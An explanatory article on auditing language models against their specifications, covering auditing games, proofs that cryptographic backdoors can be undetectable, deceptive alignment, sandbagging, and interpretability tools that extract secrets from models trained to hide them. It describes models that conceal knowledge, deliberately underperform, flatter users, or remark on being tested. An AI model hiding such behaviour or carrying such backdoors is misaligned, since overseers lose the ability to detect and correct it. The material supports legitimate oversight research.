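# Automated auditing of language models: finding how a model departs from its specification, and when that is impossible

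## What does it mean to audit a language model against a specification?

An audit of a language model investigates how that particular model's behaviour departs from its specification, a statement of how people want it to behave. The auditor, who may be a person or a program, starts with the model and the specification and must describe how the model breaks the specification. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as uncovering hidden or unintended behaviours. It presents 56 models built with defects such as flattering deference to the user or a concealed loyalty. Asking these models about their defects does not reveal them, so direct questioning alone is a poor way to audit a model.

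Nobody has a full list of the defects in an ordinary model, so nobody can mark an audit of one as right or wrong. Researchers therefore plant a defect in a model and have someone else look for it. They call this an auditing game, and most of the evidence on how well audits work comes from some version of it.

### Models, weights and access

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Today's language models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts its training text better. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations,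 the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, vary with the input. No programmer chose any of the weights, and printing them out gives only a very long list of decimals.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific body of text. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, and costs far less than training a new model. Companies fine-tune models to make them useful for a particular job, and researchers who want a model with a known defect usually fine-tune one too. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting changes in the weights are not generally interpretable, which is a problem for auditors. The fine-tuning text would give some idea of what changed, but developers often keep it private, and even when they publish it, there may be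 too much to work through.

What an auditor can find depends a good deal on what the developer lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts this access into levels. The scheme includes access to gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
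|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test questions; try by hand to provoke bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or a few activations | Use the probabilities to guide the search for bad behaviour |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and freedom to fine-tune | Search for failures with gradients; study internal mechanisms; bring out dormant abilities by further training |
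| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Trace a problem to the data or the method behind it |

Casper and his co-authors argue against relying on black-box access, first because a model has so many possible inputs that nobody can build a complete picture of it from its outputs. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss failures on other inputs. A developer who has seen the test can also adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. When Casper and his co-authors wrote, most publicly known outside audits of leading private systems were black-box audits.

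White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's internals, but they may not be able to interpret what they see. Researchers designed the auditing game to measure whether auditors can.

### From rifles to language models

The game began with networks that classify images. Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, wanted methods that would find problems reliably rather than by chance. The AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described the team's test in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post he warned was his own interpretation of Olah's views. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out what was changed. The second researcher may use interpretability tools, which are methods for reading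 a network's internals, but may not look at the cases that the network gets wrong.

Olah hoped that people who could win this game against an opponent could also catch defects that nobody had planted. Developers could then use the tools to audit a network before release, and if they found that it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger added that this requires that the system not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

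In August 2021 Hubinger adapted the game to language models in a research proposal for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation. He thought language models were the closest available thing to the general AI that worried him. He also wanted a machine to take over the auditor's job eventually, and thought it should be a language model because it would have to report its findings in words.

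The game has three players: a judge, an attacker and an auditor. The judge writes a specification and gives it to the other two. Hubinger expected that in practice one very basic specification would work for every round, such as that the model should continue a text as an average person on the internet would. A narrower one might forbid a particular fault, such as biased statements. The attacker then produces a model that violates the specification, by fine-tuning an existing model, editing weights by hand or any other means, and aims for the worst violation that will still get past the auditor. The auditor receives the altered model, including its internals, and describes in writing how it violates the specification. The judge compares this description with what the attacker did and scores it, giving partial credit if the auditor caught only part of the violation.

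Only the auditor doesn't know what the modification was. The attacker and the judge know exactly what it was, and they also know everything the auditor has done or plans to do. This makes the game considerably harder for the auditor, because the attacker can choose a defect with the auditor's particular tools in mind. In the comments under the proposal, one reader asked whether the game was essentially trojan (or backdoor) detection. Another replied that trojan detection is one version of the game, and that a big difference is the attacker's knowledge of the auditor's methods.

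### Scoring a description

In one of Hubinger's worked examples, the attacker fine-tunes a model on media from only one side of the political spectrum, and the model's answers pick up that side's bias. The auditor samples some text, tries a few simple prompts, and notices that politics comes up more often than it should. The auditor reports that someone has made the model more political. The judge gives this report a medium-low score because it is true but leaves out the slant, which is the part a user would care about.

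In another, the attacker fine-tunes the model on many false statements about which city is the capital of which country. The auditor inspects the places where the network stores facts in a form resembling a table of keys and values, and finds that the entries for capitals are consistently wrong. The auditor reports this and gets a high score.

A third example shows what the judge should do when the attacker makes a mistake. The attacker trains a model on text meant to exclude every mention of transformers, the network design behind modern language models. The auditor runs the model over all of Wikipedia and finds that it predicts the page on machine learning suspiciously badly. Further probing shows that the model can explain machine learning in general and even BERT, a well-known transformer, but not the word "transformer". The auditor reports that the model lacks the concept of a transformer,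 although the attacker had intended to remove the whole subject. The judge investigates, concludes that the attacker's removal was incomplete and that the auditor described the model correctly, and gives the auditor a high score. The attacker's intention is therefore only a guide to the right answer, and the judge decides what is actually wrong with the model.

All of these scores depend on the auditor saying how the model fails. If the judge asked only whether it fails, the auditor could answer "yes" every time and be right without examining the model, because the attacker always breaks something. Mixing in some unaltered models could fix that, but a bare "yes" would still be of little use to a developer. A developer who learns that the model is wrong about capitals knows what to correct and can quickly check the claim by asking for the capital of France. Later work has kept this requirement.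 For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instructs an automated auditor to write a specific, falsifiable description of at most 200 words.

Requiring the auditor to describe the flaw creates a problem, which a reader raised in the comments under Hubinger's proposal. Suppose the specification is to write like an average person, which no model does perfectly. The attacker does something clever involving transformers, and the auditor reports that the model does not understand that a paperclip is bigger than a staple. This is technically a breach of the specification, but every language model has millions like it, and they have nothing to do with the attack. With a specification that broad, almost any complaint is correct, so the score does not measure whether the auditor found the attack.

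Hubinger answered that each of the players could take on part of the burden, ideally all of them at once:

- The attacker can make larger changes. If auditors keep reporting some other flaw, the attacker has been more subtle than necessary and can afford a breach that stands out from the model's ordinary faults.
- The judge can write a tighter specification. It might include a baseline model for comparison, from which the auditor may draw samples but whose internals stay closed. (With the internals open, the auditor could spot a single edited neuron at once.)
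- The auditor can simply do better. There is a fact about which behaviour in this model does not normally arise from training on web text, and when the attack was a fine-tuning run, there is a correct answer as to what sort of text the attacker used.

The third answer works well in the auditing game, where a planted defect comes with a record of what someone did. It works less well for defects that arise from ordinary training, because they have no such record. The auditor then has to rely entirely on the specification being precise enough to separate a serious failure from trivial ones like the staples and paperclips.

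### The disputed rules

Hubinger favoured letting the auditor run the model freely, although Olah's version hid error cases from the auditor. Hubinger saw the reason for hiding them. The failures that worried him most are those that nobody can find an input to trigger, and an auditor who finds a defect by trying many prompts has not practised for that. But he argued that if interpretability tools still help when the auditor can test the model at will, they have shown their value, whereas a ban on testing would guarantee them a role. Free testing also forces attackers to invent defects that survive it, and he expected those defects to be more realistic and worth studying in their own right.

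Hubinger was not sure that attackers could hide a defect well enough, so he listed ways to restrict the auditor further. The auditor might use only text that already exists on the internet, so that the attacker could hide a defect in situations not found there. If that is still too hard for the attacker, the auditor might get only text from Reddit and have to find a defect that shows up only elsewhere. A complete ban on data is awkward because many interpretability tools feed artificial inputs through the network, so Hubinger suggested allowing artificial inputs while restricting natural ones. He also considered limiting computing power so that the auditor could not run an entire corpus through the model. When the auditor can test freely, the game measures what the tools add to ordinary testing. The tighter the limits on inputs, the more it measures whether the tools work without ordinary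 testing.

The training data caused less argument. Hubinger withheld it, along with any other information about how the attacker made the model, and designers of later games have mostly done the same. An auditor who could read a training file of false capitals would not need to examine the model. Withholding the data tests whether an auditor can find the fault from the model alone, as anyone would have to do after receiving a model from a developer they have no reason to trust. For real audits, Casper and his co-authors want outside auditors to see the training data so that they can trace a fault to its origin.

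Later work has split over whether auditors may compare the suspect model with a reference model. Hubinger ruled out using the original model that the attacker started from, but allowed auditors to train their own baseline using only data the rules permitted. He also considered capping the baseline's size. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which deals with models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could, takes a similar approach. Its auditors could not have the original models, try to deduce which ones they were, or compare the suspect models with each other. They did get one weak model that they knew to be harmless, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison. The stated purpose was to imitate the situation of an outside evaluator who faces a single untrusted model.

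Other researchers hand over the original. The automated auditor in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* may put a limited number of queries to both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and it also receives ready-made analyses of how the two differ inside. *Diff Mining* (2026) shows how much this changes the task. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a given piece of text and a given token, the method takes

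Δ = (score in the fine-tuned model) − (score in the base model).

A positive Δ means the fine-tuned model favours that token more than the base model does. The method computes Δ over a large collection of texts, pools the results, and ranks the tokens by how important they are to the fine-tuned model. If the attacker had trained the model on false claims about capital cities, a ranking full of city names would be a strong hint of this before anyone had asked the model a question.

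This game is much easier than Hubinger's, and success at it is only weak evidence of success at his. But it matches a common situation, in which a company fine-tunes its own model and wants to know what else changed. The subtraction doesn't help an outside auditor, or anyone worried about a defect that was already in the base model.

### Automating the auditor

Hubinger saw the game as a first step towards a more ambitious goal: a program that takes in a model and describes in plain language what is wrong with it, well enough to score well with a human judge. He expected tools for human auditors to come first, then models trained for parts of the work, such as describing what a particular neuron does or summarising how the audited model performs across a large dataset, and finally a program that does the whole job, though badly at first.

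His sketch starts with a large language model whose weights are available, and he suggested GPT-J, an open model of the time. This model needs a way to take the audited model as input. The crudest way is to give it the audited model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, which he admitted would miss most clever attacks. Another is to encode the audited model's weights as special tokens, much as some models encode images. To keep the input manageable, it would include only the neurons that matter most by some measure.

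The next step is to fine-tune the auditor on a large set of pairs, each consisting of an altered model and a description of the alteration, so that it produces the description when given the model. In the simplest version, the attacker's models are all fine-tuned on different datasets, and the auditor learns to identify the kind of dataset used for each. Once the auditor's output begins to resemble a sensible audit, people score it and training continues on their scores, which provide more information than a comparison with a fixed answer.

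Every pair requires another altered model, which is expensive to produce. Editing weights by hand is cheaper, but if all the edits start from the same original, the auditor may memorise that original and just report which weights have changed. Hubinger's remedy was to use many different models or large modifications. His check for this problem was to give the auditor a model altered by actual fine-tuning, which shifts all the weights, and see whether the auditor still works.

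Goel and his co-authors built something close to this four years later. They train an adapter, a small add-on to a network, on pairs of synthetic weight changes and known descriptions. When attached to a compatible fine-tuned model, the adapter gets that model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it, so no second model has to read its weights. They report accurate descriptions of hidden behaviours and newly acquired knowledge, and present both results as proofs of concept.

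Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter in the month it appeared. He liked the game as a way to construct benchmarks. He thought automating the auditor against a human attacker was a good long-term goal but "quite intractable given current capabilities", which was a fair judgment in 2021. Since then, language models have become good enough to run investigations with a set of tools and a page of instructions. Sheshadri and his co-authors use an agent of this type, an approach that Hubinger's sketch did not include. Automating the auditor also avoids the problem that people who have played a round know the answer and cannot play it again. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks defines the auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise the scores of auditing agents on standard tests, though he adds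 that a lot has to go right before those scores mean much.

### Why Hubinger wanted it

Most interpretability research picks one part of a network and explains it. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger calls the ability to do this best-case transparency, because the researcher can choose a question that has an answer. Worst-case transparency is the ability to answer questions about the whole model, such as "Is there anything in this model, anywhere, that does X?" Hubinger describes the difference in terms of logical quantifiers. "What does this component do?" has no quantifier, whereas the question about X ranges over every part of the model, so a good explanation of nine-tenths of the network does not answer it. The auditor in an auditing game has to answer the second kind of question, because the attacker can put the defect in whichever part the auditor understands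 least.

He cared about the worst case because he feared deception. He thought an advanced system with some understanding of its training process might learn to behave well during training and then behave differently once it mattered. Testing would not expose such a system if it misbehaved only in situations that testers could not create. He borrowed an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A program can check a proposed factorisation instantly by multiplying, so a model could behave perfectly until someone shows it the factors, and no tester today could produce that input. An auditor would have to find the condition by understanding what the model computes.

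Hubinger was very pessimistic about catching a deceptive model after training. He thought the training process itself had to check the model's internal workings as they formed and select against the wrong ones, with models helping to do the checking. He valued building an automated auditor as practice, though he did not expect the auditor to be directly useful for such checks. Building one would force researchers to find failures without an input that triggers them, to verify general properties of a model, and to make one model intelligible to another.

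A commenter on the 2022 post found Hubinger's terms "best-case" and "worst-case" confusing and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive". The commenter's more serious doubt was about Hubinger's view that understanding single parts is a necessary step towards understanding the whole. The commenter expected the whole to need a fundamentally different approach, so that progress on the parts would do little to solve the hard problem. Hubinger welcomed the disagreement and encouraged others to draw up their own maps of the field, so the question remains open.

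Another objection is that failed audits would not show that auditing is impossible. Hubinger had written that even if automated auditing did not work, researchers would learn of a concrete kind of attack that they could not build an auditor to discover, which would be a counterexample to the idea that current systems can be made safely auditable. A commenter replied that researchers could always say that their models were not yet capable enough, and that ten times the computing power or a better design might work. Hubinger granted this, but answered that they would presumably still be able to name the attacks they had failed to detect. That is worth knowing, but it is a weaker claim than his first. Repeated failures show that an attack is hard for existing auditors to find, but showing that no auditor could find it requires a proof that also covers auditors nobody has built yet.

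## Is finding a specification failure the same problem as finding a backdoor?

Researchers have proofs that cover even auditors nobody has built yet, but the proofs are about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden property that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, which can be the whole input or a small change to it. Whether the proofs also limit auditors looking for specification failures depends on how closely that problem matches finding a backdoor.

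The AI researcher Lawrence Chan (2024), in *What progress have we made on automated auditing?*, called auditing closely related to static backdoor detection. He defined this as taking a model M and determining whether some function turns any input into one on which M behaves differently. Written out, the question is whether

there exists a function b such that, for every input x, M(b(x)) ≠ M(x).

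"For every input" means that whoever holds b can use it on any input. For example, a fraudster could alter any loan application so that the bank's model reverses its decision. "There exists" makes detection hard, because concluding that a model has no backdoor requires ruling out every possible b. The detection is static because the detector is given only the model, without a suspicious input to examine.

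Read literally, this definition covers almost every model. If a classifier gives at least two different answers, b can replace each input with a fixed example that gets another answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds two requirements: the altered input must lie close to the original, and a fast algorithm with a secret key must be able to compute it. Even these don't separate a backdoor from an adversarial example, a small change that flips a classifier's answer and that often exists in honestly trained models. The paper therefore defines undetectability by how the model was made, comparing an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can tell the two procedures' models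 apart noticeably better than by guessing.

Runtime detection, also called dynamic detection, is the task of deciding whether a particular input is activating a backdoor in a model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as a game. An attacker picks an honest function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a second function that differs from f on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because if there is an attack, the trigger is the input they were given.

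This makes runtime detection a poor substitute for an audit before release. A runtime detector can catch a backdoor only when someone uses it, so a developer can't rely on it to learn beforehand whether the model has one. The auditor could run the detector on test inputs, but would still need to include one that triggers the backdoor.

### Four things an auditor might be asked for

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in it and sells customers advice on how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request. The bank could ask an auditor for any of four things:

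- to say that a defect exists ("someone has put a backdoor in this classifier");
- to describe it ("a hidden signal in the requested amount makes the classifier approve the loan");
- to exhibit an input that shows it, such as an application that the classifier approves and should refuse;
- to recover the trigger, which here means the rule for altering anyone's application.

An auditor who has the trigger can produce a bad input at will, and a bad input proves that a defect exists. But knowing that a defect exists may not make it possible in practice to find a bad input. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the altered model checks each input for a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify with a public key but only the holder of a private key can produce. When the model finds one, it gives whatever answer the signer wants. An auditor who reads the weights may notice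 the check and describe what it does, but no efficient procedure can find even one input that passes it without the private key.

Examples of triggered inputs don't always reveal how to trigger the backdoor on new ones either. When the trigger is a signature, someone who has seen many signed inputs still can't sign a new one. But in a different construction from the same paper, the trigger is a fixed pattern added to the input. Anyone who sees one input with and without the pattern can subtract the two to recover it, then use the backdoor on any input.

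Researchers in this field also score these tasks separately. In one track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants had to sort networks into clean and backdoored. In another, they had to identify the label that a backdoor produces and, as a separate contest, the trigger. Chan mentions a 2023 contest in which attempts to extract planted triggers did little better than chance.

The order of difficulty can change for ordinary faults, where finding one bad input may be easier than identifying the general fault. An auditor who asks a model for the capital of France and gets "Lyon" has found a bad input immediately, but may need many more questions to work out that the model is wrong about capitals in general.

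### From undetectable backdoors to impossible audits

Suppose that honestly trained models meet the specification and backdoored ones break it. Then an efficient auditor that receives only the model and reliably reports whether it breaks the specification is also an efficient backdoor detector, because the models that break the specification are exactly the backdoored ones. So if no efficient detector exists for some kind of backdoor, no such auditor exists either.

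The quantity that matters is the auditor's advantage:

advantage = Pr(reports a failure | backdoored model) − Pr(reports a failure | honest model).

An auditor who flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For an undetectable backdoor, every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible: it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the security parameter (roughly, the length of the secret key) grows. An auditor who flags 90% of the backdoored models must then flag almost exactly 90% of the honest ones too. A high detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that the designers of almost all published defences test them only on backdoored models, and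 so don't report a false alarm rate.

The argument only requires the auditor to say whether the model has a defect. An auditor that can correctly describe the defect, or report that there is none, can answer that yes-or-no question, so the result also applies to these more demanding tasks.

The argument needs one more step for Hubinger's game, where the model is always broken. Suppose the attacker picks at random among ten undetectable backdoors, each with a different effect. No efficient algorithm can tell a model with any of these backdoors from an honest model, so none can tell which backdoor a model has. An auditor who has to name the effect will be right about one time in ten, no better than guessing.

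Goldwasser and colleagues make an argument of the same form about robustness, the property that no small change to an input flips the answer. They suppose that there is a perfect training method, whose classifiers are always robust. With an undetectable backdoor for that method, an attacker can produce a classifier in which every input can be changed slightly to flip the answer, and no efficient algorithm can tell it from a robust one. So no efficient test can certify robustness from the classifier alone. Here the specification is robustness, and honestly trained models meet it because the argument assumes a perfect method.

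### Where the argument can fail

Whether a backdoored model violates its specification depends on what the specification covers. If a bank requires only that a classifier be right on 95% of ordinary applications, a backdoored classifier can pass, because inputs carrying the trigger almost never occur by chance. An auditor can check this kind of average accuracy on a sample, and no theorem about backdoors rules that out. The impossibility argument applies to specifications that forbid a behaviour on every input, including inputs nobody would think to test.

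Honest models often break their specifications too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One language model wrote prompts to probe each statement in the guidelines, and another judged whether the answers complied. When each company's own model served as the judge, Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The prompts were meant to draw out bad answers as well as good ones, so these figures don't measure compliance in everyday use. Some failures were due to the wording of the guidelines. For example, judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's text asked for a disclaimer and generic advice in emergencies.

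If every model breaks its specification, an auditor can truthfully say so every time. Giving the same answer for every model distinguishes honest models from backdoored ones no better than chance, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. It also doesn't help the bank, which wants to know whether its model has a backdoor. If the specification is narrowed to a clause that honest models do satisfy, such as having no secret rule for approving loans, the impossibility applies to that clause again, even if the auditor finds many other faults.

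An auditor may also know more than the weights, but not all extra knowledge helps. Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that must work against every possible attack on the training data. The detector has the whole training set, complete knowledge of what clean data look like, and unlimited computing power. If the data can take infinitely many values, the detector still does no better than chance for some combination of clean data and attack. For finite data, their bound makes a detector that works against every attack infeasible on all but the smallest tabular datasets. If the detector also knows how the backdoored data are distributed, the problem becomes a standard statistical test between two known distributions. They conclude that detectors that work in practice must rely on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not it is stated.

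Knowledge of the training process can help more. In one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct, the attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who sees these numbers can't detect the tampering, because they still look random. But the attack would fail if the client supplied the random numbers and demanded a proof that the trainer used them and followed the method. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more work than the training itself. They also suit a client who is only renting computing power, and are much harder to apply when the supplier provides the expertise as well.

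A developer auditing its own model is in a better position than the bank because it can observe training. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests using everything the developer can observe there. In the center's proof about runtime detection, the attacker holds a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily tell the backdoored function from the original. By analogy, a record of training might help the developer find what is hidden in the finished weights.

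The last premise is that somebody chose the defect so that it would be hard to find. This is true of the dishonest company in the bank example, but not of a model that goes wrong in ordinary training. ARC calls this the main difference between a backdoor and deceptive alignment, the kind of deception that Hubinger feared. Treating the training process as an adversary is a worst-case assumption. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions in the proofs, though it adds that most trained networks are already hard for people to understand.

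I think the impossibility results are best treated as a warning about untrusted suppliers. They show that there are defective models no efficient auditor can detect, but not whether ordinary training produces any of them. Chan similarly writes that a task can be impossible in theory and still work in practice.

### Why a backdoor detector would not be enough

A perfect backdoor detector would still leave most of an auditor's work undone. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training. Users did not need a secret phrase to trigger the behavior. Likewise, a model trained on false statements about capital cities gives wrong answers to anyone who asks about them, and a backdoor detector could correctly report that the model has no backdoor.

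A backdoor does not always violate the specification. Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work that proposed planting backdoors as watermarks, so that owners could recognise their models. If the specification allows this, a detector that flags the watermark has found a backdoor but not a specification failure.

Failures on ordinary inputs are easy to run into. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 will include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The auditor still has to recognise the failure and describe the pattern behind it.

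### A trigger of 40 bits

Triggers can be far rarer than that. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a certain part of its input contains one particular string of 40 bits, which the attacker chose at random. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, or about 1.1 trillion. An auditor with black-box access who tries a billion different strings will find the trigger with probability

10⁹ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or roughly one chance in 1,100. At a thousand queries a second, the billion queries take eleven and a half days, and trying every string would take about 35 years.

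A thousand copies of the model running in parallel could try every 40-bit trigger in under two weeks. But each extra bit doubles the work, and Goldwasser and colleagues have lengths such as 2,048 bits in mind for their simplest construction. No hardware could try every string of that length.

The calculation assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing. Access to the model's token probabilities would help the auditor more than a billion ordinary tests if those probabilities shifted a little whenever one more bit was right. The auditor could then start from any string, flip each bit in turn and work out the trigger in 41 queries.

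Reading the weights might save the auditor this effort. In the simplest construction, the network compares features of the input with a stored string, so an auditor who examines its structure can find the backdoor and learn how to use it without guessing. If the attacker uses digital signatures instead, the auditor may find the check but not an input that passes it, which would still be enough for the bank to reject the classifier. For certain small networks, though, Goldwasser and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that an efficient auditor can read every weight and still do no better than guess whether there is a backdoor.

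## What can an auditor read from a model's internals?

Most white-box tools work on a model's activations rather than its weights. When the auditor runs the model on some text, each layer in turn produces an activation vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for every token. In the formulas below, h is the activation vector at one layer and one token.

The main tools differ in how much the auditor has to suspect before using them.

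| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor must already suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from texts that the auditor has labelled, then new activations | A score for one property | The property itself, precisely enough to label examples |
| Logit lens | One activation | A ranked list of tokens | Roughly where to look: which prompt, layer and token |
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A list of active "features", each with a description | Roughly where to look |
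| Steering vector | A direction to add to the activations | Changed replies | The concept behind the direction, unless it comes from comparing two models |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in English | An answer in English | Enough to ask a useful question |

### From numbers to words

A linear probe is a very simple classifier for activations. The auditor gathers texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

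p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the rest. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. A calculation this simple has little room to invent information that the activations lack. But a successful probe shows only that the information is there. It might find the user's nationality in the activations of a model whose replies never depend on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a burst of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, and caution that researchers still need to think about what the presence of information entitles them to conclude.

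The logit lens needs no labels. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its last activation by a fixed matrix U to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens takes this final step early, on an activation from a middle layer:

token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the vector as the model would before its final step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The auditor then reads the most probable tokens. If "moon" ranks high in the middle layers but does not appear in the model's reply, the auditor has a lead. The method works best when a single word reveals the defect, but no single token stands for a defect like agreeing with whatever the user just said.

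A sparse autoencoder has a richer vocabulary. It is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ a(f) · d(f).

Each feature f has a fixed direction d(f), and a(f) measures how active it is at this token. Training rewards accurate sums and penalises using many features at once. It doesn't specify what the features should mean, so a person or a language model has to work that out afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active.

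Even a sparse reading can contain far too many features for an auditor to inspect. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked them with a formula borrowed from search engines:

score(f) = (average activity of f on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / how often f is active in general).

Suppose one feature has an average activity of 4 and is active on half of all text, while another has an average activity of 1 and is active on one token in 10,000. With natural logarithms, their scores are about 2.8 and 9.2, so the rare feature ranks higher.

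Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor picks a direction v and a strength α, replaces h with

h′ = h + α·v

while the model writes, and watches what happens to the reply. The usual way to get v is to subtract the activations on one prompt from those on a matched prompt that differs in a single idea. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report what happened when the auditors steered against this direction. On the three of nine safety tests where the model had noticeably remarked on being tested, the remarks became rarer as the steering grew stronger. A probe can't provide this kind of causal evidence. On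 the other hand, too large an α turns the output into nonsense.

### Getting a model to give up a secret

Cywiński and his co-authors compared these tools with black-box methods on three kinds of model they built to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The User Gender model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding that looks like random letters and digits, without revealing the instruction.

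The auditor was a small language model. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the target model, and the output of one tool. It had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

On ordinary requests, where the reply itself contains clues, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped the auditor in most settings. Cywiński and his co-authors also applied these tools to the original models, before the secrets were trained in. Those readings gave no help and sometimes misled the auditor, which showed that the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. The exception was the encoded instruction, since the original model could already decode a little Base64. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of features, which tended to be too broad for a secret as specific as a word.

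Black-box methods did better when the prompts demanded the secret outright. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message, since secrecy training may apply mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction. The white-box tools also beat reading the transcript alone on those two, but by less. Cywiński and his co-authors think the white-box tools helped less because a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it. None of the methods did well on the Taboo word, although prefilling improved when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

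This result favors black-box auditing less than it seems to, because not every developer lets outsiders write part of a reply or sample the user's side of a conversation. Cywiński and his co-authors call the latter non-standard access. They also concede that a person or a capable model might extract these secrets through a longer conversation, without special tools.

### Asking another model about the activations

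An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and fine-tune it to accept vectors as part of its prompt. To use it, the auditor runs the target on some text and copies the activations from one layer. The prompt for the oracle contains the layer number, one placeholder for each copied vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own computation, the program adds each copied vector v to the activation h at its placeholder:

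h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The bars denote the length of a vector. Dividing by ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as the existing activation h, regardless of v's length. The auditor can therefore use a raw activation, a feature from a sparse autoencoder or the difference between two activations without recalibrating.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. In some it answers questions about hidden instructions given to the target, in others it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. None of the examples uses activations from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle has to generalize beyond its training to find a secret that fine-tuning added. Training takes only about 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

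Karvonen and his co-authors tested their oracle on Cywiński's models, asking it a single question instead of using the earlier multi-step procedures. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. It equalled or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets, the exception presumably being the encoded instruction, where prefilling had passed 90%. Because the oracle named the Taboo word only about one time in five, its answers can give an auditor leads but can't confirm a finding.

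Activations contain much of the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen et al. fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and then gave the models only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to state her favourite food, which was not in the prompt. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle can therefore recover some information stored in the weights, though not much. The dataset had too few examples of each attribute to train a linear probe for comparison.

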